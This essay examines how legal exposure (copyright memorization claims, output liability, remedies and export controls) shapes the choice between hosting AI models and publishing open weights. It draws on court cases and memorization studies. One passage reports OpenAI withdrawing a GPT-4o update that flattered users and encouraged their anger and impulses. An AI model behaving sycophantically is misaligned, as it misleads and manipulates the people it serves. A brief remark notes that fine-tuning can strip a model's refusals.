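# How legal exposure shapes the choice between hosted AI access and open weights

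## Hosted access, open weights and what legal exposure means

A company that has trained an artificial intelligence model can keep it on its own servers and sell access, as Anthropic does with Claude, or publish it for anyone to download, as Alibaba does with many of its Qwen models. The choice largely determines who can use, study or misuse the model. It also affects who can sue the developer, over what, and with what chance of winning. Copyright, the law of accidental harm, safety regulation and export control treat the two options differently, and they do not all favour the same one.

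### Weights and the range of release

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that it learns in training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and that spending produces the weights. Inference means running the finished model on new input to get an output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can do this without the developer's help. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It costs far less than the original training, and it can add a skill such as legal drafting or remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

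*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to systems released in full, with code and training data. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the API, an interface through which other software sends requests to a hosted model, from the fine-tuning API, through which customers can also train their own version of it. The levels differ in what the developer can see, change and withdraw after release.

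| Level of release | What the developer sees | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Whatever its own staff do with the model | Everything | The model, at will |
| App | Accounts, prompts and outputs, as far as it keeps them | Weights, filters and standing instructions to the model | One user's access, or the whole service |
| API | Customers, requests and outputs, but little of the products behind them | The same, plus limits on how fast a customer can send requests | One customer's access, or the model |
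| Fine-tuning API | The same, plus the customer's training examples | The same, plus the rules for accepting a training job | Customers' versions too, since they stay on its servers |
| Open weights | Download counts, and variants that others choose to publish | Only later versions, which users may ignore | Its own download page, but no existing copy |

A developer that publishes its training code and data along with the weights gives outsiders more to study, but its position is otherwise the same as in the last row.

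A model can move along this range or be offered at two points on it at once. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. This was an early case of staged release, in which successive groups get access over time so that problems appear before the widest release. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 by first offering hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman. In June 2026 Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, these were the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted for the smaller group. Some safety researchers want to build on such arrangements through structured access, which would match each user's depth of access to what they need and how far they are trusted.

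Many people who use large open-weight models rent hardware or go through a company that hosts the model, because the hardware is expensive to buy. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end graphics processors even in compressed form, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, not including servers. Sometimes the host is the model's developer. Alibaba, for example, publishes Qwen weights and also charges for running the models on its cloud. A developer that does both carries the legal risks of both, so releasing the weights frees it from the risks of hosting only if it also stops hosting.

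### Control, information and irreversibility

The legal differences arise because a developer that hosts its model keeps control of it and receives information about how people use it, while one that releases open weights cannot recall them.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can control a model by monitoring its use, limiting the rate of use, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. The developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a proprietary model at any later date but can never close it again.

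In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and their impulses. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday and watched early use for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The tests before launch had mostly looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that something was off, so OpenAI made the decision based on information from real use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. If that model had shown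 the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch.

Microsoft tried to withdraw VibeVoice, an openly released model that turns text into long stretches of realistic speech. It published the model on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later it announced on the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had removed the code after finding uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". By then an outsider had saved the code and the models and put them back online, according to a notice on the software index PyPI (2025). Withdrawal does little to stop determined users, though Bengio and colleagues think that removal from the main download sites deters many casual ones.

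Because a developer controls access to its hosted models, a government can also easily order it to cut that access off. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If the weights had been published, a government could have forbidden further distribution, but existing copies would have kept working.

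How much a host knows about its customers' use of a model depends on what data it keeps, which varies by contract. Some business customers insist on zero data retention. Under this arrangement, Anthropic does not store their prompts or the model's responses once it has returned an answer, according to its *API and data retention*. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew the option for its most capable models and required 30 days of storage, arguing that it could detect sophisticated misuse only by comparing many requests. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, and Anthropic retreated less than three months after the rule began, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The company now allows exceptions that it has expressly authorised, according to its help pages.

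Control over a model and information about how people use it can both lower and raise a developer's legal exposure. A developer that can see misuse and stop it will probably prevent some harm, but a person whom the model harms anyway can argue that the developer saw the misuse, or should have seen it, and did nothing.

### The bodies of law involved

Copyright gives authors and artists the exclusive right to copy and distribute their works, and someone can infringe it without meaning to. Training involves copying works on a large scale, whether the developer later hosts the model or publishes its weights. That choice matters more if the model has memorized training text or images, which means it stores them in a way that lets someone reproduce them exactly or almost exactly. If the weights contain copies, publishing the weights may mean distributing those copies to the world.

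Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show, among other things, that the carelessness was closely enough linked to the harm, a requirement American lawyers call proximate cause. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma observe in *Untangling AI Openness* that a developer who releases a model "as is" and gives up control can argue that this link is missing, so the most irreversible kind of openness "may carry the least legal risk". A court might reject that argument.

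Products liability covers harm caused by defective products supplied commercially. Under its strict form, the claimant must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless. It is debatable whether model weights, which are a file of numbers, are a product and whether giving them away counts as commercial supply.

Unlike the other three, regulation can impose duties before anyone has suffered harm, and a government enforces them. Some rules concern disclosure, such as those in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Others restrict access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the June order to Anthropic as an unprecedented extension of export controls both to models and to providing access to them. A developer therefore does not avoid such controls by hosting.

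### Legal exposure as a sum

To compare these risks one needs a common measure. Legal exposure is the expected cost to a developer of claims, remedies, penalties and compliance. It can be written as

exposure = Σ (p × s × L) + C + R

The sum runs over every kind of possible claim. For each kind, p is the chance that someone brings it, s is the chance that it succeeds, and L is the loss if it does (damages, a settlement or a fine). C is the cost of compliance (testing, record-keeping and legal advice) plus the cost of defending lawsuits, including those that fail. R is the expected cost of remedies other than money, such as a court order to stop offering the model or to destroy copies of it.

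Control, information and irreversibility affect different parts of legal exposure. A host that spots a problem early can reduce L by stopping the harm, but s may be higher because the host could have acted sooner. An open-weight developer may have a low s in claims over misuse, because strangers ran the model on their own machines. In claims about the weights themselves, its L may be large because it can't stop copies from spreading. R can be greater for the host. An order to switch off a hosted model ends the revenue from it that day, whereas an order against a free download costs little in sales and leaves existing copies in circulation.

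A legal rule favors hosting if it raises a developer's exposure from open release more than from hosting, and favors open release if it does the reverse. A rule that raises both equally favors neither, though it may lead a developer to release nothing.

An invented example shows how the pushes combine. Suppose C and R are zero, and a developer faces claims from harmed users and claims about the weights themselves, for example from publishers who allege that the weights contain their books. If the publishers are 50% likely to sue, and a suit would have a 50% chance of winning $200m if the weights are open but a 20% chance if the model is hosted, the expected cost of their claims is $50m with open weights and $20m with hosting. Suppose the expected cost of harmed users' claims, calculated the same way, is $5m with open weights and $45m with hosting.

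| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Open weights | Hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about the weights | 50 | 20 |
| Claims by harmed users | 5 | 45 |
| Total exposure | 55 | 65 |
| Total after a ruling that doubles the cost of claims about the weights | 105 | 85 |

Open release is $10m cheaper than hosting at first, but $20m more expensive after the ruling, which raises the cost of both.

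The timing of the ruling matters because a developer that has published its weights cannot switch to hosting when the law changes, and a court's reading of existing law usually applies to past conduct. Unsettled law therefore gives a cautious developer a reason to host first. If the developer puts the chance of such a ruling at q, its expected exposure is 55 + 50q for opening now and 65 + 20q for hosting. Hosting has the lower expected exposure when q is above one third, even though open release looks better under current law. The true threshold is below one third, because a developer that hosts first can still open the weights once the courts have decided in its favour.

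No developer knows these probabilities precisely, so the formula is most useful for estimating the direction and rough size of a rule's effect. It also assumes that the developer cares only about averages. A small company that one large judgment would ruin will fear rare, enormous claims more than the formula suggests. A company with few assets may fear them less, since it cannot pay more than it has.

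### Motives besides the law

Legal exposure is one consideration among several, and often not the largest. Hosting brings in fees, while open weights can win a developer users it would not otherwise reach. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this trade-off without including lawsuits. In its analysis, openness makes it cheaper for other firms to build products on a developer's model, but some of what they learn from it also helps them switch to a rival. The most profitable degree of openness can first fall and then rise as those firms gain experience that is useful only with the original model.

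Security concerns can favour either choice. A developer may hold back weights for fear of misuse, while hospitals or cyber-defenders may want a model they can run on their own premises. Research culture also matters. The BigScience community of over 1,000 researchers built its language model BLOOM in the open as a matter of principle. In the invented example, the law at first favours open release by $10m, but a developer that expects to earn $30m more by hosting will still host.

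## When the weights themselves count as a copy

Copyright could make a model's weights unlawful in themselves, whatever anyone does with the model. The argument that this favours hosting over open release has four steps:

1. Training leaves some works memorized in the weights.
2. Weights that contain a work are a "copy" of it in the legal sense.
3. A developer that publishes the weights distributes that copy to everyone who downloads them, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission.
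4. A developer that hosts the model distributes no copy, because its customers receive only outputs.

If every step in this argument holds, publishing a model exposes its developer to a claim that hosting the same model would avoid. There is now good evidence that some models have memorized works, though only some works. The legal steps are less settled, and in July 2026 a German court found that a hosted model can also involve unlawful copying.

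### How much of a book a model stores

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, count a work as memorized only if someone can reconstruct a copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They distinguish this from extraction, in which a user deliberately makes the model produce the copy, and from regurgitation, in which the model produces it whatever the user intended. Memorization happens during training, before anyone prompts the model.

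When a model reproduces copyrighted text, AI companies have tended to blame the prompt. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over articles that GPT-4 had reproduced at length. OpenAI suggested that the newspaper had either told the model to regurgitate them or picked its examples from many attempts. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by arguing that a toothpick would infringe too, since someone could get any article from it by measuring it in the right way and translating the result. But that person would have to supply the whole article through the choice of method. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a model is not neutral, because it is better at generating some outputs than others.

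Researchers can measure that difference. In 2025 a team from Stanford, Cornell and West Virginia University, which included the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, tested how readily open-weight models reproduce books. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* explains the method. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text it computes a probability for each possible next token. The team cut every book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens. They used the first 50 tokens of a passage as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is a product:

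p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

In a shorter example from the article, with made-up numbers, a model continues "My favorite sandwich is" with "peanut" 20% of the time, then adds "butter" with a probability of 90%, "and" with 80% and "jelly" with 70%. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole phrase, 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 10%. This avoids having to generate hundreds of answers and count how often the phrase appears.

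In the first version of the study, the team counted a passage as memorized if p was above 50%. This standard is demanding because the model has to give the correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average across 50 tokens (0.5^(1/50) ≈ 0.986). A model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would reproduce the passage only about once in 200 attempts. A single wrong token also rules out a match, so near-copies do not count.

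By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024, had memorized 42% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. That figure comes from the paper's first version, which covered 36 books and five models. The latest version covers 200 books and 14 models and reports results at several probability thresholds. Each result is the share of a book's text, measured in characters, that falls inside at least one 50-token continuation whose probability meets the threshold.

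| Book and model | p of at least 50% | p of at least 10% | p of at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | 43.3% | 75.4% | 90.9% |
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | 4.4% | 15.0% | 25.5% |
| *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

*Sandman Slim* is a 2009 novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta. The training data for all three models in the table included Books3, a collection of about 200,000 books that contains both novels.

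Even a probability of 1% is strong evidence of memorization, because a model has almost no chance of producing 50 particular tokens by luck. The team checked this with books that the models could not have memorized. For one novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended, no continuation came near 0.1%, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could continue only famous passages, such as verses from the King James Bible.

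Most models had memorized very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3 on average, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. At the study's lowest threshold, 0.1%, about 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with less than 6% from similarly sized models by DeepSeek and Alibaba. The results also depended on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B's figure for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A claimant would prefer the longer prompts, while a defendant would point out that they require the user to type in several pages of the book.

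In the latest version of the study, the team got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a near-exact copy of a whole 304-page novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They gave the model only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used about 100 lines of ordinary code to search repeatedly for the most probable continuation. For this one book, the result addresses an objection from a reader of the Understanding AI article, who argued that continuing a 50-token quotation is not the same as producing the book, since a user would need half the text to get the other half. The team describes the novel as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books it tested, but the result still makes it hard to maintain that models store only general patterns of language.

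### Measuring with and without the weights

The team could work this way because it had the weights. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can pass a page of text through it and see the probability the model assigns to each token. The latest version of the study included more than 3,000 experiments, each roughly one book tested on one model, and used 394 days of graphics-processor time. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the computing would have cost about $28,000. That is less than $10 per experiment, so a publisher can afford to check its entire catalogue.

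A claimant facing a hosted model usually has to generate answers and count the matches, because the leading companies have increasingly withheld token probabilities. If the model has probability p of producing a passage, seeing it once takes 1/p attempts on average, which is two attempts at 50% and 1,000 at 0.1%. According to Understanding AI, some passages in the study would have needed more than 10 million billion attempts. A host's output filters make matches even harder to find.

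Hosting therefore hides weak memorization much better than strong memorization. The New York Times obtained dozens of examples of memorization from GPT-4 without access to its weights. The German music collecting society GEMA did something similar with Suno, a hosted music generator. According to the Munich Regional Court I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers entered a song's original lyrics, title and a musical style, repeating the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another. GEMA then chose the clearest matches for its lawsuit, which it largely won.

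In the exposure formula, publishing the weights raises both the chance that the owner of a memorized work sues and the chance that the suit succeeds. For works the model has not memorized, publishing the weights can help the developer. Kadrey's publisher, for example, can find out for a few dollars that Llama 3.1 70B stores almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, and Meta can use the same result in its defence.

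Uneven memorization also makes it hard for authors to sue together. American courts allow a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many, only if the members' situations are largely alike, and a model may have stored one member's novel completely and another's hardly at all. Most authors cannot afford to sue alone, so the legal exposure from memorization comes mainly from the owners of famous works, who are also the most likely to have the money for a lawsuit.

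### Stored text as a legal copy

The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, either directly or with a machine. A hard disk that holds a novel is therefore a copy, even though nobody can read the disk by eye. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model which has memorized a work is a copy of it in the same sense. They take no position on whether such copies are unlawful, since fair use permits some unlicensed copying. American courts have so far been unreceptive to the claim that a model is itself an unlawful version of the works in its training data. The debate was largely theoretical until researchers could measure how much of a particular book a model had stored.

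In Germany the claim has succeeded twice. On 11 November 2025, in GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich court held that the memorization of song lyrics inside a model can amount to reproduction, according to RAUE (2026), the law firm that represented GEMA against Suno. On 31 July 2026 the same court reached the same conclusion about Suno and six well-known songs, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail to save space but is still a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno could not rely on the European exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, because the court held that the exception does not cover memorization in the model (Morrison Foerster, *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*).

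One week before the Munich court's OpenAI judgment, an English judge reached what looks like the opposite result. In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith dismissed the photo agency Getty's copyright claim over the image generator Stable Diffusion, writing that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy". The Freelance, a newsletter for members of a journalists' union, describes the Munich ruling as a direct contradiction of hers.

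The two courts were answering different questions. Getty did not allege that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, as Popple and Acton (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, point out. Stability had trained the model outside the United Kingdom, so Getty relied on secondary infringement, which is liability for dealing in infringing copies. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) sets out what Getty had to prove:

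- Someone had imported the model into the UK, or had possessed, sold, hired out or offered it there.
- The model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy".
- Stability knew this or had reason to believe it.

The dispute was over the meaning of "infringing copy". Under section 27 of the UK's copyright statute, the term includes an imported article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that making the weights in the UK would have infringed copyright, so the model was an infringing copy even if it contained no photographs. The judge disagreed because, in her view, an infringing copy has to be a copy, and a model that has never stored a work is not one. She did not have to decide how much an image model stores, because Getty had conceded the point. The Munich court, by contrast, found that a particular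 model had stored certain songs.

The English judgment leaves open a claim by a publisher whose book a model has memorized, even though Getty lost. The judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible and, according to Hogan Lovells, that a download can count as an import. A publisher that could prove that the weights store its book would meet the requirement on which Getty failed. It would still have to show that the developer knew or had reason to believe that the weights contained the book, which becomes easier once researchers have published measurements of memorization. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* likewise explains that importing a model trained abroad is not secondary infringement if its weights store no copy of the work.

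According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because its claim had "a real prospect of success" and raised a "novel and important" question, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Popple and Acton expected a decision one to two months after the hearing, around the turn of the year.

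If Getty wins, a downloadable model could be an infringing copy in the UK simply because its developer copied protected works during training, even if the model has not memorized them. That would put most large models at risk and seriously threaten open release. But Popple and Acton think Stability will probably ask the court to rule that an "article" must be a physical thing. If the court agrees, secondary claims over downloaded weights would fail even when the weights store a work, and this part of the law would pose almost no threat to open release.

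### Downloads and imports

English law is currently the clearest case of copyright treating the same weights differently depending on how people use them. Stability offered Stable Diffusion both as a download and through a website. Downloading the model in London brings the weights into the UK, whereas using the website leaves them on servers abroad. Popple and Acton presume that the web version would not infringe, which would give Stability "a work-around even if it loses". A developer worried about this claim could stop offering the download to British customers and keep serving them through a website.

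In the United States, the corresponding question is how far fair use extends. In the Google Books case of 2015, an appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search service that showed only short excerpts. Google never let the public download its database, and Understanding AI argues that it "almost certainly would have lost" if it had. Weights that contain most of a novel resemble that database. Lemley and his co-authors argue that a copy a company uses only internally, as one step towards outputs that do not infringe, has a strong claim to be fair use. They find the comparison with internal copies weaker when a company sells or releases the weights, because the weights are then the product, but they do not think that this defeats the defence.

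Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B 105,029 times in May 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The team conservatively guesses that it has been downloaded one million times in total. If the weights count as a copy of *Harry Potter*, that would mean a million potentially unlawful distributions of the book.

Damages would not necessarily grow in proportion to the number of downloads. American copyright owners can often claim statutory damages without proving any loss, but the maximum is $150,000 per work, not per download. If courts found that a model contained 1,000 eligible books, the maximum would be $150m however many people had downloaded it. Owners can claim their actual losses instead, and those could in principle grow with downloads. But they would be hard to prove, because anyone who wants a pirated novel can find one far more easily than by running a 70-billion-parameter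 model. The exposure therefore depends mostly on how many protected works a model has memorized. Nobody knows that number for any leading model, and the team tested only about 0.1% of Books3. The team still warns that if the number proved particularly high, damages and destruction orders could threaten the existence of the companies that train these models.

### Copies on a host's servers

Every server that runs a hosted model holds a copy of its weights, even though customers do not receive them. The Suno case shows how much this can matter. Suno is an American company that runs its website from the United States, but to reduce delay it uses an outside provider's edge servers, which are machines placed close to users. For customers in Germany, the model is stored on edge servers in Germany.

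The Munich Regional Court I ordered Suno to stop reproducing the songs in Germany by storing them in the model's parameters. It also ordered the company to stop communicating them to the public there by offering such a model or an application that uses one. Suno faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, the court considered that offering the model and the application already infringed copyright. It also held Suno responsible for the songs its customers generated.

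Suno could move the model to servers outside Germany and accept a slower service. This would satisfy the order about storage, but the order about offering the model to the German public would still apply. The English route of keeping the weights abroad and serving customers over the internet therefore does not work in Germany as the Munich court reads the law.

A rule like this can reverse copyright's effect on the choice between hosting and open release. In the previous section's invented example, claims about the weights cost a host an expected $20m and an open developer $50m, because the publishers had only a 20% chance of beating the host. If the host's copies were as unlawful as published ones, and that chance rose to 50%, the host's expected cost would also be $50m. Its total exposure would rise from $65m to $95m, while the open developer's would stay at $55m.

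The reasoning could also make open models riskier for the people who use them. If storing weights that have memorized a song counts as copying the song, then a German company that downloads such a model to its own servers makes a copy, and so does a cloud provider that keeps the model ready for customers. The Munich court did not have to decide this, because nobody had published Suno's weights. A business that wanted to avoid the question might prefer a service hosted by somebody else.

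Higher courts may still overturn these rulings. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) noted on 19 August that the OpenAI judgment was under appeal, and RAUE said the Suno judgment was not yet final when the court issued it.

### Orders to stop or destroy

Besides awarding damages, an American court can order infringing copies to be destroyed or otherwise reasonably disposed of. For a company that sells access to a single large model, such an order could be worse than any likely damages award, because the company might have to retrain the model without the disputed works. The order would also give the copyright owner what they wanted, because the company controls the copies.

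An order against an open-weight developer would achieve much less, because existing copies would stay in circulation, as they did after Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice. People who had already downloaded the weights would not normally be parties to the case, and the copyright owner might not know who or where they were. The owner could pursue download sites and cloud companies one at a time, but would also have to deal with fine-tuned and compressed versions, many of which would probably still contain the text.

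Because open release cannot be reversed, it protects the developer from one remedy but makes others more likely. A judge who cannot have the copies recalled may see more reason to award money, and an owner who learns of a planned release has a strong reason to seek an order before it happens. A host, by contrast, can comply with an order by replacing the model, perhaps with one trained to memorize less, but it may have to do so before its appeals are over. For example, GEMA can provisionally enforce the main prohibitions against Suno if it provides security of €150,000 for each.

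### Whether copyright discourages openness

Lemley, who used to represent Meta, dislikes the implications of his own findings. If a host can filter its outputs and keep its token probabilities private, while an open-weight developer gives every potential claimant the means to test for memorization, copyright law penalizes openness. "It's kind of perverse," he told Understanding AI. The harm to authors is also hard to see, since a novel hidden in downloadable weights is unlikely to cost its author many sales. In the latest version of the study, he and his co-authors argue there is no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than proprietary ones.

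Grimmelmann, who has worked with several members of the team, is less sure that courts will do so. He told the same outlet that sharing weights is "a kind of public service" and that judges might be less sceptical of companies that do it. This is plausible in the United States, where fair use lets a judge weigh a use's purpose and public benefit. The public-service argument would help less in Munich, where the court asked whether a specific exception covered the copying, or in an English dispute about the meaning of "infringing copy". A company that publishes weights for download worldwide needs a defence that works in all three countries.

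A developer can reduce memorization before release by removing duplicate texts from the training data, and it can run the team's test on its own model for the same few dollars per book. Lemley and his co-authors oppose blanket protection for open-weight models partly because developers can take these precautions. Meta seems to have done little to limit memorization, as its later models generally memorized more than its earlier ones. Such precautions would lower legal exposure wherever liability depends on stored text, as it did in Munich and in Mrs Justice Smith's reading of English law. If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's argument, however, a model could be an infringing copy without storing anything, and the precautions would do little for a developer whose model British users download.

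## Who is responsible for what a model produces

People complain about what a model produces more often than about what it stores. The output might be a chapter of a novel, a false accusation or a sexual image of a real person. A host can block many such outputs before anyone sees them, but its own machines produce the ones it misses. A developer that only publishes weights cannot block outputs, but it does not produce them either, because other people run the model.

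A simple formula shows how these two facts compete. Suppose people send a model N requests a year, and a share r of the outputs would be unlawful. A filter stops a share f of those, and a is the chance that a court holds the developer responsible for one that gets through. The expected number of unlawful outputs for which the developer is liable is

N × r × (1 − f) × a

Suppose a model receives one billion requests a year and would respond unlawfully to one in a million, or 1,000 in all. If a host's filter stops 99% of these responses and courts hold the host responsible for the rest, the host is liable for 10. If the developer releases the weights instead and no filter is used, all 1,000 reach users, but courts might hold the developer responsible for only 0.5% of them, or 5. Hosting carries less liability once that share exceeds 1%, or 10% if the host's filter stops only 90% of unlawful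 responses.

### Filters and fair use

In June 2025, two judges of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled two days apart on whether training AI models on books is fair use. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) concerned Claude, a hosted model, while *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) concerned Llama, which people can download. Both companies won on the training question, and in both cases it mattered that users could not extract the books from the models.

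Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized the authors' books almost word for word and could have reproduced them. But Anthropic used software to filter users' prompts and the models' answers, and the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached the public. Alsup wrote that they would have "a different case" if one had.

He compared the filters to the limits in Google Books, the search service from the 2015 case. Google permanently blocked one page in ten and limited how much of any book a user could see, so that people could not use the service to read books for free. These limits worked because the scans stayed on Google's servers.

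The comparison suits a hosted model better than an open one. If Anthropic had published its weights, anyone could have run the model without the filters and asked it for the books. An open developer could still rely on Alsup's view that any copies inside the model served a transformative purpose, meaning that they helped to create something different from the books. But he did not rule on the model's unfiltered output, which the authors had not challenged, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

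Meta won with safeguards in Llama's weights rather than a filter around the model. It had trained Llama further not to output certain text from its training data. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract the thirteen authors' books and could get no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them. The authors' expert extracted that many in 60% of tests on the version most prone to reciting text, but agreed that Llama could not reproduce a significant percentage of the books. Judge Vince Chhabria pointed out that Google Books had let users see up to 16% of a book without significantly harming its value to the author.

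An open developer can defeat a claim over its model's outputs if the model cannot reproduce the claimant's work. The owner of a book that Llama has memorized, such as the first *Harry Potter* novel, would have a stronger case. Chhabria noted that the 16% in Google Books consisted mostly of scattered snippets, and that a continuous block of that size would raise "a very different question". Safeguards in the weights are also easier to remove than filters on a server, because users can fine-tune the model.

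Some copyright claims cost a developer the same whether it hosts its model or publishes the weights. Judge Chhabria thought the plaintiffs' most promising argument was that AI models could flood the market with competing books, though they had barely made it. Filters don't protect a developer from that claim, because the competing books need not copy anything. The most expensive part of the Anthropic case concerned how the company obtained its books. Judge Alsup held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle.

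An agreement to maintain filters can also resolve part of a lawsuit. In 2023 Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic because Claude reproduced song lyrics, and they asked the court to restrain the company while the case continued. In January 2025 the judge approved an agreement about Claude's outputs, in which Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails, apply them to new models, and investigate any failures the publishers reported. An open-weight developer could make such a promise about its next release, but not about copies that people had already downloaded. For a host, an agreement like this makes a shutdown order less likely, but the host must keep maintaining the guardrails.

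### Whose output it is

How much a host gains from filtering depends on whether courts hold it responsible for what gets through. The Munich court held Suno responsible for its customers' songs, and in the earlier GEMA case it held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics that ChatGPT produced. The court reasoned that the prompts were simple and that OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and operated them. An open-weight developer also chooses the data and designs the model, so this reasoning would not completely clear it, but someone else operates the model and may have altered it.

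In another Munich case, the court took a similar approach outside copyright. It temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers through AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. The summaries had tied the publishers to scams by mixing them up with other companies. According to Techdirt, the court called the summaries Google's own content and Google a direct infringer, because they made new statements instead of pointing to what others had written.

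The European Union's highest court may soon set a rule for all member states. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. Gemini can search the web and base its answers on the pages it finds, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, gave his opinion, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises. He thinks that an answer can infringe a press publisher's rights in two situations:

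- The chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall.
- The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

Anyone may repeat the facts in an article. Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter that use credibly and effectively. Under this test, a good filter would stop more unlawful answers and make the host less likely to be responsible for the rest. A developer that only publishes weights retrieves no articles. If another company connected those weights to web search and offered the result as a chatbot, that company would probably be the provider.

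Like Company may still lose. Its example was an answer about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, in which Gemini made up a pool, the pool's dimensions and the public's reaction. Szpunar thought this answer did not appear to meet his test, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). At an earlier hearing, Google's lawyer acknowledged that a statistical system cannot completely rule out reproducing memorized text, Eunseo Hong reported for Courthouse News. A rule requiring perfect filters would therefore leave every host exposed to liability, but Szpunar asks for effective ones. The judges are still deliberating, and his opinion does not bind them.

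American law gives a host more room to blame the user. In 2008 an appeals court held that a cable company had not itself copied television programmes when its servers recorded them at subscribers' command. A host could similarly argue that whoever types the prompt makes the copy. But the cable subscribers chose particular programmes, while someone who asks for a picture of a superhero may not know that the model will draw one that a film studio owns. The argument is therefore stronger when the user deliberately asks for a protected work than when the model supplies one unasked.

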